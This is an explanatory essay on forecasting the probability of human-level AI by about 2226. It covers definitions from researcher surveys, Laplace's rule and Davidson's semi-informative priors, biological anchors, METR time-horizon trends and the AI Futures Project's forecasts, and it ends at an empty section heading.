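# The probability of human-level AI within two centuries: estimates, expert and public views, and what they mean for safety work

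## What is being estimated, and why the horizon matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people can. METR's *AGI*, a short guide by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, traces an early definition to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, writing on international security, described systems that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Several companies now say they intend to build AGI. Researchers, forecasters and members of the public have estimated the chance that somebody will succeed, including the chance of success within about two hundred years, or by roughly 2226. Over so long a period, the answer depends more on what counts as AGI and what could prevent it altogether than on the pace of this year's research.

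### Credences, medians and expected values

A forecast of this kind is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2226. Each figure is a cumulative probability, the chance that AGI arrives at any time up to that date, so it cannot fall as the date gets later. Ana's median year is 2060, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The remaining 10% is the chance she gives to AGI not having arrived by 2226. A forecaster whose cumulative probability never reaches 50% has no median year.

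Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a voucher pays $100 if AGI exists by 2060 and nothing otherwise. Ana gives AGI by 2060 a probability of 0.5, so the voucher's expected value is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0, or $50. If the deadline were 2226, her probability would be 0.9 and the expected value would be $90.

A few published medians are conditional and need to be read with care. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a standing panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it does arrive by then, a median year of 2050. If the panel's medians are treated as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. That chance reaches 60% in 2065, and the unconditional median, the year when it reaches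 50%, falls in the late 2050s.

### How the definition moves the answer

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions in METR's guide require $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year.

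Two of the wordings that matter most for forecasts come from one survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

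The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a narrower definition of AGI, a commercially sold system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Strictly, the panelists were forecasting whether more than half of them would one day agree that such a system exists.

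| Wording | Physical work | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Counts | Below that of human workers | Irrelevant |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | Counts | Below that of human workers | Irrelevant; it is enough that the machines could be built |
| 90% of non-physical tasks | Does not count | Up to five times that of human labor | The system must be on sale, though few people need be using it |

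A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so HLMI and FAOL ought to arrive at about the same time. Yet the researchers' combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, objects to this gap because occupations are only bundles of tasks. It guesses that respondents may have pictured a world that still employs human priests, although the instructions told them to ignore advantages that come from being human. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause either. They point out that only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and that the FAOL respondents had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons and a job they expected to be among the last automated. If the two phrases describe the same event, the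 69-year gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content.

Estimates also change when definitions differ in substance. In 2022, a forecasting tournament known as the XPT asked superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in such contests, several questions about AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could fully replace human labor or that transformed the world as profoundly, but 3.8% under a definition that required world output to exceed its previous record by more than 15% in a single year. Yet 80,000 Hours reports that superforecasters in the same tournament gave a median of 25% by 2048 under the criteria of the forecasting site Metaculus, which include some robotics but no long independent projects or original science. These forecasts predate ChatGPT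 and are now poor evidence about when AGI will come, but they are still good evidence of how much an estimate can change when only the definition changes.

Surveys that use the same label can define it differently. Sarma and colleagues note that an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom used HLMI for systems that do *most* professions at least as well as a *typical* person, a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply.

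The time between AI meeting different thresholds for "human-level" depends partly on how uneven its abilities turn out to be. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to keep combining superhuman skill in some domains with subhuman performance in others, so "human-level" is not a single point on a line. Such a system would meet an "every task" threshold only when it reached human level on its worst task. It could meet a 90% threshold decades earlier, even if progress is quick, because that threshold leaves out the worst tenth of tasks.

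Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects the economy. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first installations. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag may be much shorter for AI.

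### The claim that AGI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, which would leave nothing to forecast. Their informal definition is a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...". They don't require the system to be built like a human mind, and they don't require it to avoid all mistakes or master every field, because no human does. They also want to judge machines the way we judge other people, whose general intelligence we infer from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads.

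Erika Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California lists three increasingly strong levels of evidence: conversation good enough for a Turing test; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. According to the essay, frontier language models had reached the first two levels by early 2026. In one experiment from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

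*Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models may already be a kind of AGI. *Position* (2026), which argues that language models still lack an essential form of memory, describes this as a minority view.

The main objection is that matching human output does not establish human-like intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that "AGI" originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on tests. They cite an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people became less confident or withheld judgment, while the models tended to classify confidently. The reply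 also plays down AI's mathematics as a rapid recombination of known techniques on sometimes obscure problems. That part is now less convincing because AI systems have since proved far harder results, but the point about confidence does not depend on it.

Philosophers took the same worry further in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin recalled an old counterexample in which a large enough look-up table could, in principle, produce all the right replies at a keyboard, though nobody would call it intelligent. So behavior alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, and what we know about how it came to behave as it does is fair evidence. Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues define AGI. They measure it against what humans can do, but when critics bring up tasks that involve a body, they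 dismiss the demand as bias in favor of humans.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that language models differ from people because we already have a sufficient explanation of what the models do: engineers built them to predict tokens (fragments of text). No such alternative explanation is available for people. This seems too strong as a test of intelligence. A finished neuroscience would also explain human behavior by a known mechanism, and nobody would conclude from it that people are not intelligent.

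Forecasters can leave most of this dispute unresolved. HLMI, FAOL and the 90% definition concern what work gets done and at what cost, so a look-up table that did every job better and more cheaply than people would qualify, whether or not it was intelligent. A reader can also accept everything in the *Nature* essay and still think HLMI is decades off, because Chen and colleagues deny that speed, efficiency and profitability are part of general intelligence. By their standard, human-level AI already exists, so the two-century probability is 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, polled about three months after the essay appeared, were clearly using a different standard.

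### Two centuries instead of twenty years

A twenty-year forecast is mostly about speed. If a funding collapse or a moratorium holds research up for ten years, it uses up half of the window. The same delay takes one-twentieth of a two-hundred-year window, and the forecast barely moves. Even the gap between HLMI and FAOL matters less, because 2047 and 2116 both fall well before 2226. Over two centuries the question is less "when" than "whether", and it is easier to approach from the other side, by asking how 2226 could arrive without AGI:

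- AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends this position on the ground that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that would have to be reproduced.
- AGI is possible but takes longer than two hundred years, because the problem is very hard or because progress stalls and does not recover. Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power and tighter credit among the things that could bring on another "AI winter", a period of dormant research.
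- Civilization is interrupted. A war, a pandemic or some other catastrophe ends the research or destroys the economy that supports it, and recovery does not come in time.
- People forbid it. Public backlash or regulation stops the work, and the prohibition holds almost everywhere for most of the period.

If we file each AGI-free future under one heading only, so that nothing counts twice, the estimate is a subtraction:

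P(AGI by 2226) = 1 − P(impossible) − P(takes longer) − P(interrupted) − P(forbidden)

If the four headings get 3%, 3%, 2% and 2%, subtracting them from 100% leaves 90%. These figures are only illustrative, but the calculation makes extreme answers harder to defend, since a result of 1% requires the four headings to add up to 99%.

It also shows what a survey may have left out. Respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science suffers no major disruption, which excludes most of what falls under the third heading. If someone answers 95% on that assumption and thinks there is a 10% chance of such a disruption, their overall probability should be at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. It should be higher if they think AGI could still arrive after the disruption.

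Two people can agree on the two-century figure and on very little else. Ben and Carla both say 90%:

| AGI by | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 1% |
| 2046 | 78% | 10% |
| 2120 | 88% | 50% |
| 2226 | 90% | 90% |

Ben's median year is 2030 and Carla's is 2120. Their probabilities of AGI within twenty years differ by 68 percentage points, so they would give a government quite different advice about the coming decade. They also have different reasons for doubt. Ben thinks that if AGI has not come fairly soon, something has probably ruled it out, while Carla thinks it will just take a long time. Suppose 2120 passes without AGI. Ben had given that outcome a 12% chance, and only 2 of those 12 points were for AGI arriving between 2120 and 2226, so his probability of AGI by 2226 drops from 90% to about 17%. Carla had given it a 50% chance, with 40 of those 50 points for the same interval,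 so her probability drops only from 90% to 80%. A burst of rapid progress this year might move her median decades earlier but barely change her two-century estimate.

The estimate is one factor in the case for AI safety work, meaning research and policy intended to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. In its simplest form, the expected value of that work is the chance that AGI arrives, times the chance that it would otherwise go badly, times the chance that the work prevents this, times the value of what it saves. Critics have called the argument a Pascal's Mugging, in which expected-value reasoning favors a real sacrifice for a minute chance of an enormous benefit. Whether the label fits depends on the whole product. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of then going badly, and a particular project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that, the project's chance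 of making the difference is 9 in 100 million, almost entirely because the project itself is so unlikely to succeed.

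## Estimating from seventy years of research without AGI

AI became a research field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and building AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. Seventy years later, nobody has built a system that meets a demanding definition such as HLMI. Anyone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that human-level AI already exists will not see this as a record of failure. The simplest way to turn the record into a probability, dividing successes by attempts, must be wrong, because it gives 0/70, or zero, and would have given zero for every invention before it was made.

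### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the reverse of this problem. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Dividing successes by attempts gives a 100% chance of a sunrise tomorrow, even after only three sunrises. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and dividing successes by attempts.

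For AGI, each year of research counts as an attempt, and every attempt so far has failed. After n failures, the rule gives the next year a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With n = 70, that is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The chance of failing in every one of the next 200 years is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 270/271. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 71/271, or 26%, so the chance that AGI arrives within 200 years is 74%.

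Applying the rule in 1956 clearly shows the weakness of this figure. It would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. It would be 83% if an attempt lasted two years and 99% if it lasted a month.

### Four inputs in place of one rule

Davidson (2021) tried to repair the rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was then told once a year how much time, labor and computing power had gone into AI research, and that AGI did not yet exist. He asked what that person should believe in 2021. The answer is a prior, the probability someone holds before considering more specific evidence. He called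 it "semi-informative" because it draws on common sense and the history of technology but not on how AI works or what it can do. His definition of AGI also required the software to do the work for no more than a human would cost.

His version has four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance, judged before any research began, that the first year of research would produce AGI. Laplace's rule sets f at 1/2, which gives one of the most ambitious projects in science an even chance of succeeding in its first year.

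Virtual successes are imaginary successes added to the record, as in Laplace's sunrise, and their number determines how fast repeated failure lowers the original estimate. Suppose f, the initial yearly chance, is 1/100, and a century of failure follows. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/200. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/1,100, and with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson thought a tenth lowered the estimate far too much, since a long run of failure is no great surprise if the yearly chance was only 1 in 100. He thought ten lowered it too little, because nobody knew in advance exactly how hard AGI would be. He favored values between 0.5 and 1.

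The two remaining inputs are the start date, before which failure provides very little evidence, and the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year or some amount of research or computation.

### The formula and what it gives for two centuries

With one virtual success, choosing f = 1/300 is like starting with a record of one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Real failures simply join the pile. After n of them, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/f + n). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together, as before, gives the chance of success within m more years:

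P(AGI within m years, after n years of failure) = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

For n = 70 and m = 200, the results are as follows.

| First-trial probability f | Chance within 200 years, as judged in 1956 | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within 200 more years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99.5% | 1 in 72 | 74% |
| 1/100 | 67% | 1 in 170 | 54% |
| 1/300 | 40% | 1 in 370 | 35% |
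| 1/1,000 | 17% | 1 in 1,070 | 16% |
| 1/10,000 | 2% | 1 in 10,070 | 2% |

Seventy years of research without AGI should mainly lower the estimates of people who started out optimistic. Someone who began with f = 1/2 has to give up a near-certainty, while someone who began with f = 1/1,000 already expected a long wait and has little to revise. The lack of success so far is therefore a weak argument for a tiny probability.

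The 200-year figure falls below 1% only if f is below about 1 in 20,000. With one virtual success, the median waiting time is 1/f − 1 years, so someone using such a low f would have thought in 1956 that 20,000 years of sustained research would give only an even chance of AGI. Thinking that very low values of f are more likely than higher ones is not enough to bring the figure below 1%. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to f = 1/300 and 90% to values so low that AGI would effectively never come. After updating on the seventy failures, this person's 200-year figure is still about 3%.

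With a 1956 start and one virtual success, the formula's 200-year probability also cannot exceed about 74%, whatever the value of f. A forecaster who says 90% must be relying on something besides the record of failure, or on different values for the other inputs.

Those settings matter less than f, but they still make a noticeable difference over two centuries. With f = 1/300, using half a virtual success instead of a whole one lowers the probability from 35% to about 28%. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as Davidson thought a human brain might have, raises it from 35% to 38%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since the beginning of civilization, lowers it to below 3% if each year counts as one trial. But this assumes that a year in the Bronze Age offered the same chance of AGI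 as 2020. When Davidson instead weighted the early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, which gives a probability of 25% to 28%.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The estimate depends mostly on f, so it is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing f's value. Davidson looked for reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the attempt to build AGI, and asked what value of f would have suited each group.

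He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, then adjusted downward because the list leaves out projects that failed. His conservative estimate gave such a project a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to f = 1/300. His optimistic estimate was 50% within fifty years, or f = 1/50. He thought values of f below 1/3,000 were hard to defend, because even 1/3,000 would mean only about a 3% chance after a hundred years of work by a serious field.

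Two other comparisons set upper limits on f. If scientists were pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020, a high f for each would imply that many of them would arrive within a decade, which nobody expects. This suggested a ceiling of about 1/100. Technologies that transform work and society as deeply as AGI might are also very rare. He counted two in all of history, assumed that they become more likely as technological progress speeds up, and arrived at a ceiling of 1/130.

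The comparison with mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he trusted it least because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The research group AI Impacts had studied how long notable conjectures stay open, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year.

From these arguments he settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He called each argument fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His reviewers proposed other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. He was unsure what values these would suggest, but someone arguing for a very low f would have to rely on them. These comparisons are poor in one respect, because human brains show that general intelligence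 can exist in a physical system, while alchemists had no working example of making gold cheaply from lead.

### Counting effort instead of years

With f = 1/300 and one trial per calendar year, the chance of AGI by 2036 came to 4%. But a calendar year is a crude unit, because a year when thousands of people work on AI with huge computers ought to count for more than a year when a few dozen people share a mainframe.

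Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. On this definition, a field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more. He assumed that a typical field grows 4.3% a year, as the American research workforce did between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in published papers. This gives AI about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field, and doubles the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 to 8%.

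He also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. He set the chance of success per trial in several ways and averaged the results. One way was to convert research into computation. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while the total stock of AI research roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. Other ways started from biology. For example, one assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, which he estimated at 10²⁴ operations. Computation was growing so fast that many trials would happen before 2036, and the average chance of AGI by then came to 15%.

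Over two centuries, effort-based counting has a less obvious consequence. The number of researchers cannot grow quickly forever. At 12.9% a year there would be about 360 million AI researchers by 2100. Once the workforce levels off, each further 1% of accumulated research takes longer than the last, and the trials thin out. Davidson calculated how this affects the very long run, judging from 1956 and supposing that growth stops in 2100:

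| How trials are counted | AGI within 150 years of 1956 | AGI within 300 years of 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, f = 1/300 | 33% | 50% |
| Researcher-years, workforce growing 4.3% a year until 2100 | 33% | 40% |
| Researcher-years, workforce growing 12.9% a year until 2100 | 60% | 65% |

If the chance of AGI depends on research effort, most of that chance falls before about 2106. The following century and a half adds only five to seven percentage points, so a 200-year forecast is not much higher than an 80-year one. The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI systems join the research workforce, which would continue to add trials after the number of human researchers had peaked.

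### Leaving room for impossibility

The calculations so far assume that AGI is possible, but some people argue that it isn't. To account for this, we assign some initial credence to AGI being impossible and increase it with each failure, since failure is certain if AGI is impossible but not if it is merely difficult.

Suppose we start with a 10% credence that AGI is impossible, and f = 1/300 if it is possible. After seventy failures, the credence that AGI is impossible rises to 12%, and the probability of AGI within 200 years drops from 35% to 31%. A starting credence of 20% lowers that probability to 27%. The starting credence would have to be about 97% to bring it below 1%.

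With Laplace's f = 1/2, seventy straight failures would be very unlikely if AGI were possible. They therefore raise an initial 10% credence that AGI is impossible to 89%, which lowers the 200-year probability from 74% to 8%. Expecting early success thus leads to a much lower forecast than expecting AGI to take a long time. Davidson found updates of this size implausible and took them as a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

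For his overall estimate, he combined models based on calendar years, researcher-years and computation with the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. He chose an initial weight for each by intuition, then adjusted the weights according to how well each had predicted the failure to develop AGI by 2020.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
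| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

In the central forecast, the cumulative probability of AGI reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% only after 2100, according to Epoch AI's visual guide to the method, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022). The figures for 2100 depend on rough guesses about spending and computer prices many decades ahead.

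### Objections to treating research as a series of trials

The "first trial" is hard to identify. Nobody at Dartmouth could have built AGI by the following summer, yet the basic model makes 1956–57 the most likely year for it to appear, because AGI can first appear in a later year only if all the earlier ones failed. Davidson accepted that this is unrealistic. One remedy is to start counting later, once success had become at least conceivable. He also chose f to give a reasonable-looking chance over fifty or a hundred years, rather than asking anyone to judge the first year directly. With this method, it doesn't matter whether time is divided into months or years, because f shrinks to match shorter trials.

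A related objection is that the yearly chance of success isn't constant. AGI may need several breakthroughs, some of which have to wait for others, so the chance should start near zero and rise. To test how much this matters, Davidson built models in which AGI requires multiple separate achievements, keeping the chance of success over the first century the same. Success became much less likely in the early decades and somewhat more likely in the later ones. For f = 1/300, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* defended the method on similar grounds, arguing that f and the reference classes affect the estimate most.

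This defense depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. In these models, only one may remain. If we knew of three independent problems, all unsolved after 64 years of work, the chance of solving all three by 2036 would be 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous f = 1/2 for each. The chance by 2120 would be 22%. So a critic who can name several missing ingredients has a good argument against AGI in the next decade and a weaker one against AGI in the next two hundred years. The argument also assumes that the problems are independent, so that solving one doesn't make the others easier.

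A ban or a war would change the yearly chance too. The formula can account for part of this, since a year without research is a year without a trial. If a worldwide ban stopped all work for 50 of the next 200 years, m would be 150, and the figure for f = 1/300 would fall from 35% to 29%. If research continued for 50 years and then ended permanently, the figure would be 12%. The likelihood of such a ban can't be estimated from the record of failed attempts, so it has to come from other evidence.

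Another objection is that the formula would also give a respectable chance to the arrival of the Messiah and the discovery of the philosopher's stone, which people have awaited or sought for far longer than seventy years. Davidson replied that the inputs would differ in these cases, because no serious scientific field is close to making them its central aim, the search began much earlier, and there is more reason to suspect they are impossible. The reply is fair, but it means that the estimate depends on judgment about the particular case, and the formula only keeps that judgment consistent. Davidson also admitted that his choice of f would probably not change if someone made the definition of AGI slightly easier or harder to meet, so the method cannot distinguish HLMI from a somewhat less demanding standard.

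The most serious limitation is that the method takes no account of what AI can do. Someone isolated since 1956 would not know how capable the machines of 2021 were. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, to see what the bare record supports, and acknowledged that for some people it is the most important evidence. At the time, he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. He therefore calculated how the estimate would change if AGI had not arrived by 2025 either, and the central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. By any demanding definition, AGI had not arrived by 2025. But AI has also advanced very quickly since 2021, and the method does not account for that progress.

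These figures are a starting point from 2021 and need to be updated on later evidence. Bayes' theorem does this by converting each probability to odds and multiplying by how much more likely the new evidence would be if AGI were coming within 200 years than if it were not. If that ratio were ten to one for everything learned since 2021, a number chosen only for illustration, a starting figure of 35% would become 84%, and a skeptic's 2% would become 17%.

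## Estimating from the speed of AI progress

Davidson's priors deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do. Forecasters who include that evidence began by estimating how much computation AGI would need and when someone could afford it. Most now look at how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do longer and harder tasks.

### Computation as the yardstick

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became known as "biological anchors". She used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Her anchors ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She spread her credence across this range, then projected how fast spending would rise, chips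 would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. In her model, such a system became likely once developers could afford the computation required, and her median date was around 2050.

Davidson later built a model of AI "takeoff" on the same foundation, adding a feedback loop in which partly capable AI attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. For his published simulations, he drew the uncertain inputs at random, with a median requirement of about 10³⁶ operations using 2022 algorithms. AGI arrived by 2029 in 10% of the simulations, by 2043 in half and by about 2070 in 80%. In 89%, AI could automate the whole economy before 2100.

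The weak point of this method is that nobody can observe how much computation human-level AI requires. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 factors of ten. Growth in affordable computation, counting better algorithms, would cover that range in 17 years at tenfold a year, or in 51 years at tenfold every three years. Companies have since trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations without producing AGI by any demanding definition, which is evidence against the bottom of the range but doesn't rule out the rest.

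### The length of task an AI can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may need only minutes.

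Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR times people on each task and runs each model on it about eight times. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way, but it is stricter and therefore shorter.

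When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time had fallen from 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative.

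She did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the best models could complete nearly all the tasks in the test and few tasks were long enough to tell them apart. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis did not test.

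### Turning a trend into a date

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster also has to decide what horizon is long enough. If h is today's horizon, H the required one and D the doubling time, then:

Time to wait = D × log₂(H / h)

Take h as the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and suppose that AI could take over software engineering once it had a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 167 times as long, which takes 7.4 doublings. At four months each, they take about 30 months and end in 2028. At seven months each, they end in 2030. Other choices give other years:

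| Required 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | 2030 | 2033 | 2038 |

Errors in the required horizon change the estimated date relatively little, because a horizon 480 times longer takes only nine more doublings. The doubling time matters more, and it may not stay constant. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The one-year horizon then arrives in 2027. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by the middle of 2029. If the doublings get slower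 instead, the dates in the table are too early. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay on the January 2026 data, predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing spending and can no longer grow so quickly.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. Its forecasts use three milestones:

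- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is the closest of the three to AGI, and a higher bar than matching people in general.

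The group's model uses the time horizon to estimate how much "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs. It then simulates how automated research speeds up further progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the published forecasts also draw on the forecasters' intuition and on arguments that the model leaves out.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
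|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April change. METR had revised its tasks, and new models had stayed on the fast trend. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

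Kokotajlo's two revisions bring the date given by the simple formula above forward by about 20 months, close to the change in his actual median. One of the revisions was a judgment about how good the latest model seemed, not a measurement.

By August the group had lost some confidence in the horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder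 would arrive in May 2028.

The starting figure for uplift was very uncertain. A METR experiment had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Responses to an internal survey at Anthropic had averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a starting figure of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and a figure of 4 moves it to September 2027.

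### The autumn revision

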